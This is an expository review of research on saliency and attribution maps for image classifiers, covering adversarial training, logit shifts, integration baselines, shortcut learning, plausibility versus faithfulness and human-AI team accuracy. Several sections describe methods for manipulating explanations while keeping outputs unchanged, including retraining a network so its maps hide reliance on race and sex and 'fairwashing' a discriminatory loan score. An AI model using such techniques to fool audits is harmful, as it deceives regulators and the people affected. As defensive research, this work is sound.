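Thresholds help a network resist attack. Suppose an adversary lowers every coordinate by 0.35. The sum falls from 1 to −0.75, so the standard network's score drops from 2 to −1.5 and its answer flips. In the robust network, the third coordinate still contributes 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95 and the other four subtract only 0.05 each, so the score is 0.75 and its answer stays the same. When the team trained real networks with 10,000 hidden units on this data, both kinds classified every example correctly, and their gradients followed the pattern in the table.

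Whether leakage is an error depends on what relevance means. If it means local sensitivity, the standard network's gradient is correct, because a small rise in x₁ would raise the score as much as the same rise in x₃. But the gradient does not show what this answer was based on, since only x₃ contained anything. Shah and colleagues concede that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, though they object that a user who sees the patterned block highlighted will conclude that the network relied on the pattern.

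### A different network, not a cleaner picture of the same one

This is the strongest evidence that a map's appearance and its relevance to the decision can improve together. The attribution method stayed the same, the clearer maps did better on photographs, and in BlockMNIST the position of the evidence did not depend on anyone's opinion. The result also fits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that meaningful and faithful explanations must come from training.

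But this comparison is between different networks, not between methods applied to one network. Adversarial training changed the calculation from a sum to a set of thresholds. If a developer has a standard horse classifier with a speckled map and trains a robust copy, the copy's clean map may be faithful to the copy. It doesn't establish what the original relies on, which may still be the watermark or patterns too faint to see.

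Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain mathematically why the maps become sparse. For a linear score w·x, an adversary who can change every pixel by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|. Training against that adversary therefore works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is known to push many of them to zero. They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the width grow and ε shrinks, training settles on a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among those, has the best balance of small gradients and low complexity. The theorem concerns an objective that only loosely matches adversarial training, and it does not cover deep networks. Still, under this explanation, the maps are sparse because of the function that the network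 learns.

The change has a drawback. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on three datasets, including ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes. It measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels score equally and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the attribution. Each cell gives the standard network's result first and the adversarially trained network's second.

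| | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Sparsity of gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST** | 89.9, 79.9 | 9.5, 67.7 | 0.54, 0.74 |
| **CIFAR-10** | 90.9, 80.5 | 4.8, 54.3 | 0.49, 0.68 |
| **ImageNette** | 96.3, 70.8 | 1.6, 12.2 | 0.51, 0.53 |

On ImageNette, the robust network lost 25 points of accuracy, and its maps were barely sparser. On all three datasets, the robust networks' maps also became less stable relative to the output and could change noticeably while the logits hardly moved. Bhusal and colleagues reduced this problem by blurring the feature maps inside the network during adversarial training.

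Nielsen and colleagues found no general link between robustness and faithfulness. They repeatedly added a tenth of the attribution map to the image and measured how fast accuracy fell, reasoning that a faithful map would disturb the pixels that matter. Across one set of everyday photographs and three of medical images, neither of their two robust networks was consistently better than the standard one, although earlier work had found robust networks' maps more plausible. When they used the plain gradient, however, a Bayesian network, which treats its weights as probability distributions, did best.

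This result conflicts less with that of Shah and colleagues than it appears to. One of the robust networks was trained on images with random noise and the other was the Bayesian one, so neither was trained adversarially. The test also favours the plain gradient by design, since the gradient is the direction in which a small step changes the output fastest. The study does show that "robust" covers several kinds of network, and that a clearer map from one of them is not necessarily more faithful.

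### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret raise an objection that applies to both sharp and noisy gradients. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and decisions unchanged for every image. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Take a classifier with three pixels and two classes, whose logits are 2x₁ for horse and x₂ for cow, and add 5x₃ to both.

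| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| **Horse logit** | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 5x₃ |
| **Gradient of horse logit** | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 5) |
| **Cow logit** | x₂ | x₂ + 5x₃ |
| **Gradient of cow logit** | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 5) |
| **Gradient of horse minus cow** | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

For an image with all three pixels at 1, the logits are 2 and 1 before the change and 7 and 6 after it. The probability of horse is 0.73 both times. A map of the horse logit now ranks the third pixel first, although that pixel cannot affect the answer. Wang and Wang's corner pixel, which added equally to every digit's logit, was a special case of this change. The function g could also be one whose gradient looks like a clear picture of a horse.

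The difference between the logits is unaffected because g cancels. The gradient of the log-probability is also unaffected, and for this image it is 0.27 × (2, −1, 0) in both networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) showed the contrast on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After a change of this kind, Grad-CAM maps computed from logits consistently marked the top left corner, while maps computed from probabilities did not change.

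The argument proves that a network's decisions do not constrain its logit gradients. It does not prove that ordinary logit maps are wrong, because nobody adds such a function to a network by accident. Probabilities have drawbacks too. When a network is very confident, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so small disturbances can dominate it. The ripple trick also works on the loss.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients often resemble the object because a classifier also contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. If exp(f_c(x)) measures how typical image x is of class c, the gradient of the logit shows how to make the image more typical, which need not be what distinguishes that class from other classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made this implicit model better or worse. Accuracy stayed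 between 72 and 78 per cent, but the gradients were visibly clearer when the implicit model was better and noisiest when it was worse. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect.

They used each network's gradients to choose the pixels least relevant to the *standard* network. Gradients from the networks with clearer maps did this better than the standard network's own. This should worry anyone who relies on removal tests, because it means a map can do well on one by showing where the evidence for an object usually is, even if the map comes from a different network.

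But the logit shift does not explain the DiffROAR results. Shah and colleagues repeated that test with gradients of the loss, which the shift cannot alter, and the standard ResNets again scored below zero for small k while the robust ones scored above zero. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients in general. Where they are unavoidable, they recommend using them only on networks trained with penalties like theirs. Explaining the difference between two logits is a simpler precaution.

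### Curved paths and noise baselines

Some recent methods try to get cleaner maps from an unchanged network by improving integrated gradients. A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened pictures unlike anything in the training data, so these methods use an image generator to produce a curved path from random noise to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that this changes both the starting image and the path, so nobody knew which improved the scores. With fixed endpoints, changing the path cannot change the total attribution, only how it is divided among the pixels.

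They tested each change separately on three photograph collections and two classifiers. They used two generators: PixelDiT, whose paths are fairly straight, and a diffusion model, whose paths curve more. The table gives averages. "Tracks effects" is the correlation between the scores of random groups of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are replaced. "Class similarity" measures how similar the maps for two classes are, and lower is better.

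| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Tracks effects | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black baseline, straight line** | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.61 |
| **PixelDiT path** | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.58 |
| **Diffusion path** | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| **One noise baseline, straight line** | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.53 |
| **Average of 16 noise baselines** | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.40 |
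| **Guided backpropagation** | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.98 |

The generated paths beat the black baseline, but a straight line from a single image of random noise did about as well or better without a generator, so the gains came from replacing black with noise. Straightening the diffusion paths while keeping their endpoints improved 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened 3. For PixelDiT, straightening improved 10 and worsened 13, so curvature helped somewhat there, mainly on one measure of rank order. Giving each photograph a starting image made for a different photograph lowered the deletion score in all 12 settings, which suggests that matching the two was not helping either.

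Averaging over 16 noise images ranked first on seven of the nine measures, although it needed 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single line. It also visibly reduced background speckle, so a cleaner map of the *same* network scored better on faithfulness tests. Neither adversarial training nor the BlockMNIST experiments could show this. The correlation of 0.207 is still low, and the tests replace pixels with an average colour, which has the usual problems.

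Guided backpropagation, which Kavak and Wachinger could run only on the convolutional classifier, also makes clean maps. Its brightest pixel fell on the object 84 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the 16 averaged baselines. But its scores did not correlate with the effects of replacing pixels, and its maps hardly changed with the class, as in earlier tests.

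## What a sensible-looking map is evidence of

In Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, guided backpropagation put its brightest pixel on the object almost as often as the best method, although its scores were unrelated to the effects of replacing pixels. In that comparison, a bright spot on the object was therefore not evidence that a map was faithful. A sensible-looking map could be evidence of faithfulness in other cases, but only if faithful maps look sensible more often than unfaithful ones.

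### How far appearance should change a belief

A diagram in *Unifying VXAI* covers the same four cases as the earlier table of the horse and the watermark. A person who judges a map by its appearance reaches the correct conclusion in only one of them. But the four cases may not be equally common, so this count doesn't measure how reliable appearance is.

Bayes' rule does this properly. If F means that a map is faithful and S that it looks sensible, then

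P(F | S) = P(S | F) P(F) / [P(S | F) P(F) + P(S | not F) P(not F)].

Suppose there are 100 faithful maps and 100 unfaithful ones, and 80 of the faithful maps look sensible. How strongly a sensible look suggests that a map is faithful then depends on how many of the unfaithful maps also look sensible. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | 5% of unfaithful maps look sensible | 90% of unfaithful maps look sensible |
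|---|---|---|
| **Sensible-looking maps** | 80 faithful, 5 unfaithful | 80 faithful, 90 unfaithful |
| **Chance that one of them is faithful** | 94% | 47% |
| **Odd-looking maps** | 20 faithful, 95 unfaithful | 20 faithful, 10 unfaithful |
| **Chance that one of them is faithful** | 17% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, a sensible appearance slightly lowers the probability that the map is faithful, and an odd appearance raises it from 50 to 67 per cent. We should expect this if unfaithful methods nearly always produce maps that show the animal.

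The starting probability matters too. If only one map in ten is faithful, a sensible appearance raises the probability that a map is faithful to only 64 per cent, even in the favourable case. Looking at more maps from the same method may not help much, because a method that traces outlines will trace them in every photograph.

A developer may care more about whether the network relies on the horse than about the map. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it does and a 50 per cent chance that the map is faithful. Suppose also that faithful maps look sensible exactly when the network relies on the horse, while 90 per cent of unfaithful maps show the horse whether or not it does. A sensible map then raises the probability that the network relies on the horse from 80 to 89 per cent, but lowers the probability that the map is faithful from 50 to 47 per cent. A sensible map can therefore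 be mild evidence in favour of the network without being evidence in favour of the method.

Someone who treats a sensible-looking map as strong evidence that the map is faithful must assume that an accurate network uses the evidence a person would use, so that faithful maps look sensible. They must also assume that unfaithful maps usually look wrong.

### Whether an accurate network has to use the object

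The first premise is the reasoning behind the pointing game and most other localization scores. The object determines the correct label, so a network that gets the label right has presumably used the object, and a faithful map should mark it.

Wang and Wang, who used the corner pixel to argue against such scores, also show that a network can be accurate without any knowledge of objects. They took networks with random weights and altered each ImageNet photograph invisibly so that the network would classify it correctly. This raised an untrained VGG-16's accuracy from 0.1 to 99.96 per cent. Its Grad-CAM maps for the altered photographs looked far less sensible than those of a trained VGG-16, and under a localization score this would have been wrongly taken as a fault in Grad-CAM. The example is contrived, since the alterations encoded the right answers, but ordinary training data can also contain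 shortcuts.

In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. One classifier was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. The LRP maps for the neural network marked the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier mostly marked the lower left corner, where the tag was.

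Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction switched from "car" to "horse". The implausible map was therefore right about what the classifier used, though the pointing game would have counted it as a miss. The plausible map was apparently right too, so the premise held for one accurate classifier but not the other.

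Similar shortcuts occur in medicine. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The networks seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even good results on outside data would not prove that a network relies on signs of disease.

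Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined collections of COVID-19 X-rays using networks designed to detect specific shortcuts. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, image sharpness and contrast helped separate positive from negative cases. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. A network that relied on sharpness might well respond to the edges of the ribs and lungs, so a faithful map of it could look medically sensible.

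Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list further published cases, including a pneumonia network that relied on hospital-specific markers and cancer networks that relied on a laboratory's staining patterns. They attribute this to networks' tendency to learn the simplest feature when several predict the label. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut, so accuracy stays high until the network processes images without it.

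These cases do not show how often accurate networks ignore the object, and researchers probably look hardest where they already suspect a problem. The premise may be true of most photographs in a collection with uninformative backgrounds. But a developer can't assume that the network hasn't learned a shortcut when using the map to check for one.

Comparing several methods on the same network does not solve this problem. On the Fisher vector classifier, a method that always marked the horse would have scored higher than LRP in the pointing game.

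### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

A faithful map of a shortcut is useful only if someone notices the shortcut. The neural network that recognised horses properly had its own shortcut for aeroplanes. Its input had to be square, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue background. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used this padding.

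They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes maps for a collection of images and groups similar maps together, so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. They confirmed the finding by padding the images differently, which strongly changed the network's output. The maps had contained the information, but people looking at them individually had missed it. However, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with collections in which very few images lacked the shortcut.

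Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem by training networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added an artificial cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of its answers switched to the associated class. In their normal networks, fewer than 10 per cent switched.

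The table gives their results for the tag as SSIM scores (1 means identical), with bone age first and dog breeds second. The first two rows compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network relying on the tag, image with tag** | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.88 |
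| **Normal network, image with tag** | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.81 |
| **The two networks' maps compared, image without tag** | 0.37, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.64 |

The first row is encouraging in that the maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but the maps of normal networks also highlighted it. For dog breeds, the two rows are almost the same, and the plain gradient scored higher for the network that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag there was hardly any evidence that the network used it. Shared blank areas also raise SSIM, which may account for some of the similarity in both rows.

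The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer to the problem. The guided backpropagation results support this conclusion, since the maps were similar for the two networks. For the other three methods, the similarity was weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But no one could learn from that difference about a tag that isn't in the picture. Maps from any two separately trained networks might differ as much, so a comparison between two normal networks would have been a useful control.

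All the methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend maps for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue. The developer should choose images that contain the suspected cue and explain the class associated with it. Even then, the developer needs a normal network for comparison because of the false alarms.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It offers a way to compare all types of explanation method on this task. The two conclusions are compatible, because maps of a sound and an unsound network may differ in ways that a calculation can detect, as SpRAy did with the padding, while a person looking at them one by one sees nothing wrong.

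### Maps made to order

Guided backpropagation contradicts the second premise, that unfaithful maps look wrong, because it partly copies the photograph. Several groups have also produced whatever map they wanted while leaving the network's answers nearly unchanged.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered the image. Starting from a photograph x, they searched for a nearly identical picture x′ that minimised

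‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution map, t is the map they wanted and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the map toward the target, and the second, weighted by γ, keeps the output where it was. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, or a map that spelled out a sentence. This worked for six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each method, and the classification never changed.

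This is possible because ReLUs have kinks, so a tiny change in the image can switch many slopes between 0 and 1 while barely changing the score. If a smooth curve, log(1 + eᶻ), replaces the ReLU, the slope rises only from about 0.498 to 0.502 as z goes from −0.01 to 0.01. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that such smoothing limits how much the gradient's direction can change between nearby images with the same output. Using smoothed ReLUs, they recovered something close to the original maps. As with SmoothGrad, though, the map then describes a smoother function than the network itself.

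These manipulated maps are not necessarily all unfaithful. The plain gradient of the altered dog picture is still the correct gradient at that picture, so it correctly describes local sensitivity. But the experiment shows that we can't infer the evidence behind the answer from the shape of the map, since the shape changed completely while the visible content and the answer stayed the same.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained the network and left the images unchanged. They added a term to the usual training objective that penalized maps without the desired form. In one version, the maps had to mark the border of every photograph. In another, the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" had to swap places in pictures that contained both. On VGG19, the swap with LRP succeeded in about 95 per cent of test pictures,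 while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 72.4 to 71.3 per cent. The swap failed almost entirely on another network, DenseNet121.

Retraining seems to have made the maps wrong without much changing which pixels the network relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 that they had retrained so that its Grad-CAM maps would no longer highlight the pixels they originally ranked highest. Removing pixels in the original map's order affected the original and retrained networks almost identically. Removing them in the new map's order affected both networks less than removing them in a random order. SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate, because a convincing result lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct answer is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 points.

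Most of these altered maps looked odd, but the same procedure can produce reassuring ones. Heo and colleagues trained a network to predict income from personal data, and LRP gave race and sex high importance. They then retrained the network with a penalty on those two scores. The explanation no longer showed either, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator who received only the second network would have had no warning that it might still rely on race and sex.

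Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show with a loan example why this is so easy. A bank's score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, which severely discriminates against women. The bank now adds taxes paid as a third input. Taxes are always 0.4 × income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing any decision. For a man with an income of 1 (in suitable units), gradient times input gives these contributions:

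| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original formula** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Altered formula** | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

A woman with the same income scores −0.8 under both formulas, but the second explanation makes gender look trivial. That explanation is correct for the altered formula, because raising income without raising taxes would increase the score enormously, although no real applicant could do that. Treating income and taxes as one factor would give 400.1 − 400 = 0.1 and expose the discrimination again.

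Photographs allow far more of this manipulation because neighbouring pixels depend on each other, so photographs vary in many fewer ways than they have pixels. If a photograph consists of D numbers but the data vary in only d independent directions, they determine the network's slope only in those d directions. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any desired gradient map, there is another classifier that has identical outputs on all the data and whose map, after rescaling, differs from the desired one by a mean squared error of at most d/D. In experiments on three collections of small images, they made the maps show the number 42 while changing accuracy by about 0.2 per cent.

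Their remedy keeps only the part of the map that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the loan example, this turns the gradients of both formulas into roughly (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender dominates again. Images require estimating those directions first, which took 48 hours on four graphics processors for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The resulting maps were also less noisy, as Anders and colleagues expected, because training leaves the discarded part largely undetermined.

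None of this is likely to happen by accident, so a developer examining an honestly trained network need not worry much about it. A regulator or customer should worry, because the company supplying the network may want its maps to look good. A sensible map is therefore weak evidence for them, even if it would be decent evidence for the developer.

### Where people look and what a detector uses

The best evidence for the first premise comes from object detection, in which a network has to find and label every object in a scene. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, recorded the eye movements of people searching for vehicles in photographs of traffic. Forty-nine people viewed the first set of 160 photographs, and 27 viewed a second set of the same size. The researchers turned the points where people looked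 into smooth attention maps, then scored these maps as if they were attribution maps for two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN.

In most cases, the human maps scored better than the attribution methods on insertion, though the participants knew nothing about the detectors. The human maps also scored better on deletion for YOLOv5s, but not for Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues discount the Faster R-CNN result because fragmented maps can distort deletion scores. They suggest that people and detectors use similar features in this task and that the attribution methods describe those features poorly.

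Besides pointing at the right things, the human attention maps had the advantage of being smooth. The detectors' attribution maps were grainy or had a grid pattern, and compact regions tend to do well when they are restored to a blank picture. Smoothing the attribution maps to the same degree would have been a fair control. Even so, showing the detectors the places where people had looked restored much of their confidence, and because the test didn't retrain them, this result is evidence about the original detectors.

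The same group found the reverse for image classification, where human attention maps for 144 ImageNet photographs were less faithful to two classifiers than Grad-CAM maps were. People asked to explain a label produced more faithful maps than people asked only to name the object, perhaps because they looked at more of the relevant features. The difference between detection and classification makes sense, because it is hard to locate a car without using the car itself, while a classifier can get the right answer from the background.

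Liu and colleagues also tested whether the individual detector maps that looked most human were the most faithful. The correlation between similarity to human attention and the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. For deletion, both correlations were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in insertion scores. In this task, human attention was a good guide to what the detectors used on average, but a particular map's similarity to human attention was almost no guide to its faithfulness.

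### Changing the map or changing the network

People who want more sensible maps can change the attribution method or the network. Liu and colleagues changed only the method. Their method, HAG-XAI, combines a network's gradients and feature maps using eight adjustable numbers, which they tuned to make the maps resemble human attention. For object detection, the new maps were both more plausible and more faithful on most measures, and the advantage carried over to a different collection of photographs. For classification, they were more plausible but in most cases slightly less faithful.

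We would expect this if the tuning moves maps toward the places where people look, whatever the network does. The tuning then helps only when the network uses those same places, and otherwise hurts. Informal selection has a similar effect. Suppose each of ten unfaithful methods has a 5 per cent chance of producing a sensible map of a photograph, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a researcher tries all ten and publishes the best-looking map, its appearance is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than if they had tried only one method.

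Training the network is different, because it can change what the network uses. As with adversarially trained networks, a clearer map may then be a correct map of a different calculation. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering questions about pictures. Its maps show how much each part of the picture contributed directly to the words the model wrote. For 8,080 questions, a box marked the part of the picture needed for the answer. During training, the model wrote eight responses to each question, and the procedure made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response scored points for a correct answer, the right format, and the share of its map that fell inside the box.

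| | Brightest point in the box (%) | Share of the map in the box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| **Trained without the map reward** | 32.6 | 25.3 |
| **Trained with the map reward** | 38.6 | 30.1 |

More than half of the improvement in the maps came from training the model only to answer correctly. That training moved the maps toward the evidence that people had marked, which gives the first premise some support. Adding the map reward also improved the answers, raising the average across nine benchmarks by 1.5 per cent. A version trained on the map reward alone, without checking whether answers were correct, did only 0.6 per cent worse than the full version. These effects would be hard to explain if the training had changed only the maps.

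Gong and colleagues treat overlap with the boxes as a measure of faithful reasoning, but it measures whether the model uses the right part of the picture only if the maps themselves are faithful. They tested the maps' faithfulness with deletion and insertion, and the maps did as well as or better than most alternatives. However, they ran those tests on an original model, before the training that rewarded the maps.

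That order matters because Heo and colleagues also trained networks for both accuracy and map position, and got false maps. They adjusted the weights directly to move the map, while the training in *Saliency-R1* only made responses with well-placed maps more likely, which leaves less room for misleading maps. But the maps include only direct contributions, so information from outside the box could still reach the answer indirectly. One could test whether the answers had come to depend more on the marked evidence by covering the boxed region, and then an equally large region elsewhere, both before and after training.

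## What people gain and lose by judging maps by eye

The main argument for letting people judge attribution maps is that the maps are meant for people to read. A doctor gains nothing from a perfectly faithful map that makes no sense to them. *Unifying VXAI* includes plausibility among the aims of an explanation partly because people interpret and accept an explanation more easily when it fits their expectations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) describes users who found technically correct explanations unintelligible, wanted ones tied to the care context, and never asked how the algorithm worked. The paper argues that such users may benefit more from an explanation that makes sense in their setting than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm, but it still lists plausibility and fidelity as separate criteria.

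Most researchers who appealed to human judgement did not ask any users. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a way of explaining a model. One in three offered only examples as evidence, and one in five tested the explanations with users. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023; XAI stands for explainable AI) cites a count from the review, in which 68 of 181 papers that evaluated explanations quantitatively measured plausibility. Measuring how well maps overlap with hand-drawn outlines compares them with human opinion, but does not show whether they help anyone.

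### Six assumptions behind plausibility

Jin and colleagues, in a paper they were still revising in 2025, examine three benefits that people expect from plausible explanations and three beliefs that make plausibility seem like a natural standard for judging them.

| Assumption | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Plausible explanations make a network understandable** | They can, but so can implausible ones that show clearly what the network used |
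| **They make it transparent** | Transparency depends on whether the explanation matches the network, not on whether it matches human opinion |
| **They make it trustworthy** | They raise trust in individual answers, including wrong ones, and this can destroy trust in the whole system |
| **A human explanation is the right standard of comparison** | The right standard is the network's own decision process |
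| **Raising plausibility improves the attribution method** | It may improve the network instead, or only make the method more persuasive |
| **A convincing explanation points to a correct conclusion** | Current methods do nothing to ensure this |

They illustrate the first reply with a network that tells bees from flies. A heatmap that marks a flower puzzles the viewer. If a caption adds that the network used the flower, the viewer understands the decision, although a flower is a poor reason for identifying a bee.

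The formal version of the second reply is less convincing. Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility and faithfulness are independent given the map, because people's expectations determine one and the network determines the other. But this implies only that a plausibility score tells us nothing about faithfulness beyond what the map already does. The map's appearance may still be evidence of its faithfulness, depending on how often unfaithful maps look sensible.

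The fifth reply depends on the difference between changing the network, as Gong and colleagues did, and changing only the attribution method, as Liu and colleagues did. When the network stays the same, choosing the method with the most plausible maps makes the explanations more persuasive whether the network's answers are right or wrong.

### Convincing maps of wrong answers

Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a *misleading explanation*. Suppose a network classifies a mule as a horse because of its head and legs, and the map marks those parts. The map is faithful, but the head and legs also look like good reasons to answer "horse", so a viewer who is unsure about the animal may accept the mistake.

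This danger differs from that of a map that marks the horse when the network relied on the watermark, where the answer is right but the map shows the wrong reason for it. Jin and colleagues assume throughout their main argument that the maps are reasonably faithful, so their objection to plausibility would remain even if researchers had solved the problem of faithfulness. For the same reason, their argument is not evidence that plausible maps tend to be unfaithful.

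A reanalysis of a study of 35 neurosurgeons examined whether plausible maps persuade people. Each surgeon classified brain tumours on 25 MRI scans as high or low grade, first unaided and then again after seeing the network's answer with a heatmap. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the network and 3.82 for the 95 that did not.

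Jin and colleagues report that plausibility still had an effect after they controlled for how easy each scan was. But the surgeons had formed an opinion before they saw the map, and some may have rated the map highly because it supported that opinion. They may also have agreed with the network for reasons unrelated to the map, and the researchers could not distinguish this from accepting the network's advice.

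Jin and colleagues also compared 16 attribution methods on 370 tumour predictions, measuring plausibility by each map's overlap with an outline of the tumour. Methods with more plausible maps on average also produced a larger share of misleading explanations. This is unsurprising because the methods all explained the same predictions, so a method whose maps overlap more with tumours in general will usually do so when the network is wrong too. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge they could not tell whether the pattern holds among highly faithful ones.

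It would be more useful to know whether maps look worse when the network is wrong. In earlier work on two medical tasks, the same group found no significant difference in plausibility between maps for correct and incorrect predictions. In another analysis, on brain tumours, they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and prediction quality, so across these studies an implausible map was at best a weak sign of a mistake.

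### When a person and a network do better together

Two theorems by Jin and colleagues show why that warning matters. They concern *complementary performance*, in which a person working with a network is more accurate than either alone. In their model, the person either accepts the network's answer or ignores it and decides independently, and a more plausible explanation never makes the person less likely to accept.

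The first theorem is that a person and a network working as a team cannot be more accurate than the better of the two if a map's plausibility is unrelated to whether the network is right. The person then chooses between their own answer and the network's with no information about which is right in that case, so the team's accuracy is an average of theirs.

The second theorem gives the conditions for doing better. Let A be the network's accuracy and H the person's. Let a₁ be the share of the network's correct answers that the person accepts, and a₀ the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. If the person is equally accurate on the cases that the network gets right and wrong, the team's accuracy is

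A × a₁ + H × [A(1 − a₁) + (1 − A)(1 − a₀)].

The first term counts the correct answers the person accepts, and the second counts the cases the person decides alone and gets right. Complementary performance requires the total to exceed both A and H. The table shows three examples for a network with 80 per cent accuracy and a person with 70 per cent.

| Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Team accuracy (%) |
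|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75.0 |
| 70 | 50 | 79.8 |
| 90 | 30 | 87.4 |

In the second row, the person is more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones, but the team still does slightly worse than the network alone. The person must reject enough of the network's mistakes to make up for the correct answers they also reject.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple. A real doctor may weigh the network's opinion instead of accepting or ignoring it, and may notice a mistake from the scan itself, even when the map looks plausible.

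Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) reached a related result, without referring to explanations, in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider agents whose probabilities are calibrated, so events they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. Any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless it essentially always follows the same agent. Their result does suggest one arrangement with guarantees, in which one agent catches the other's "obvious" errors.

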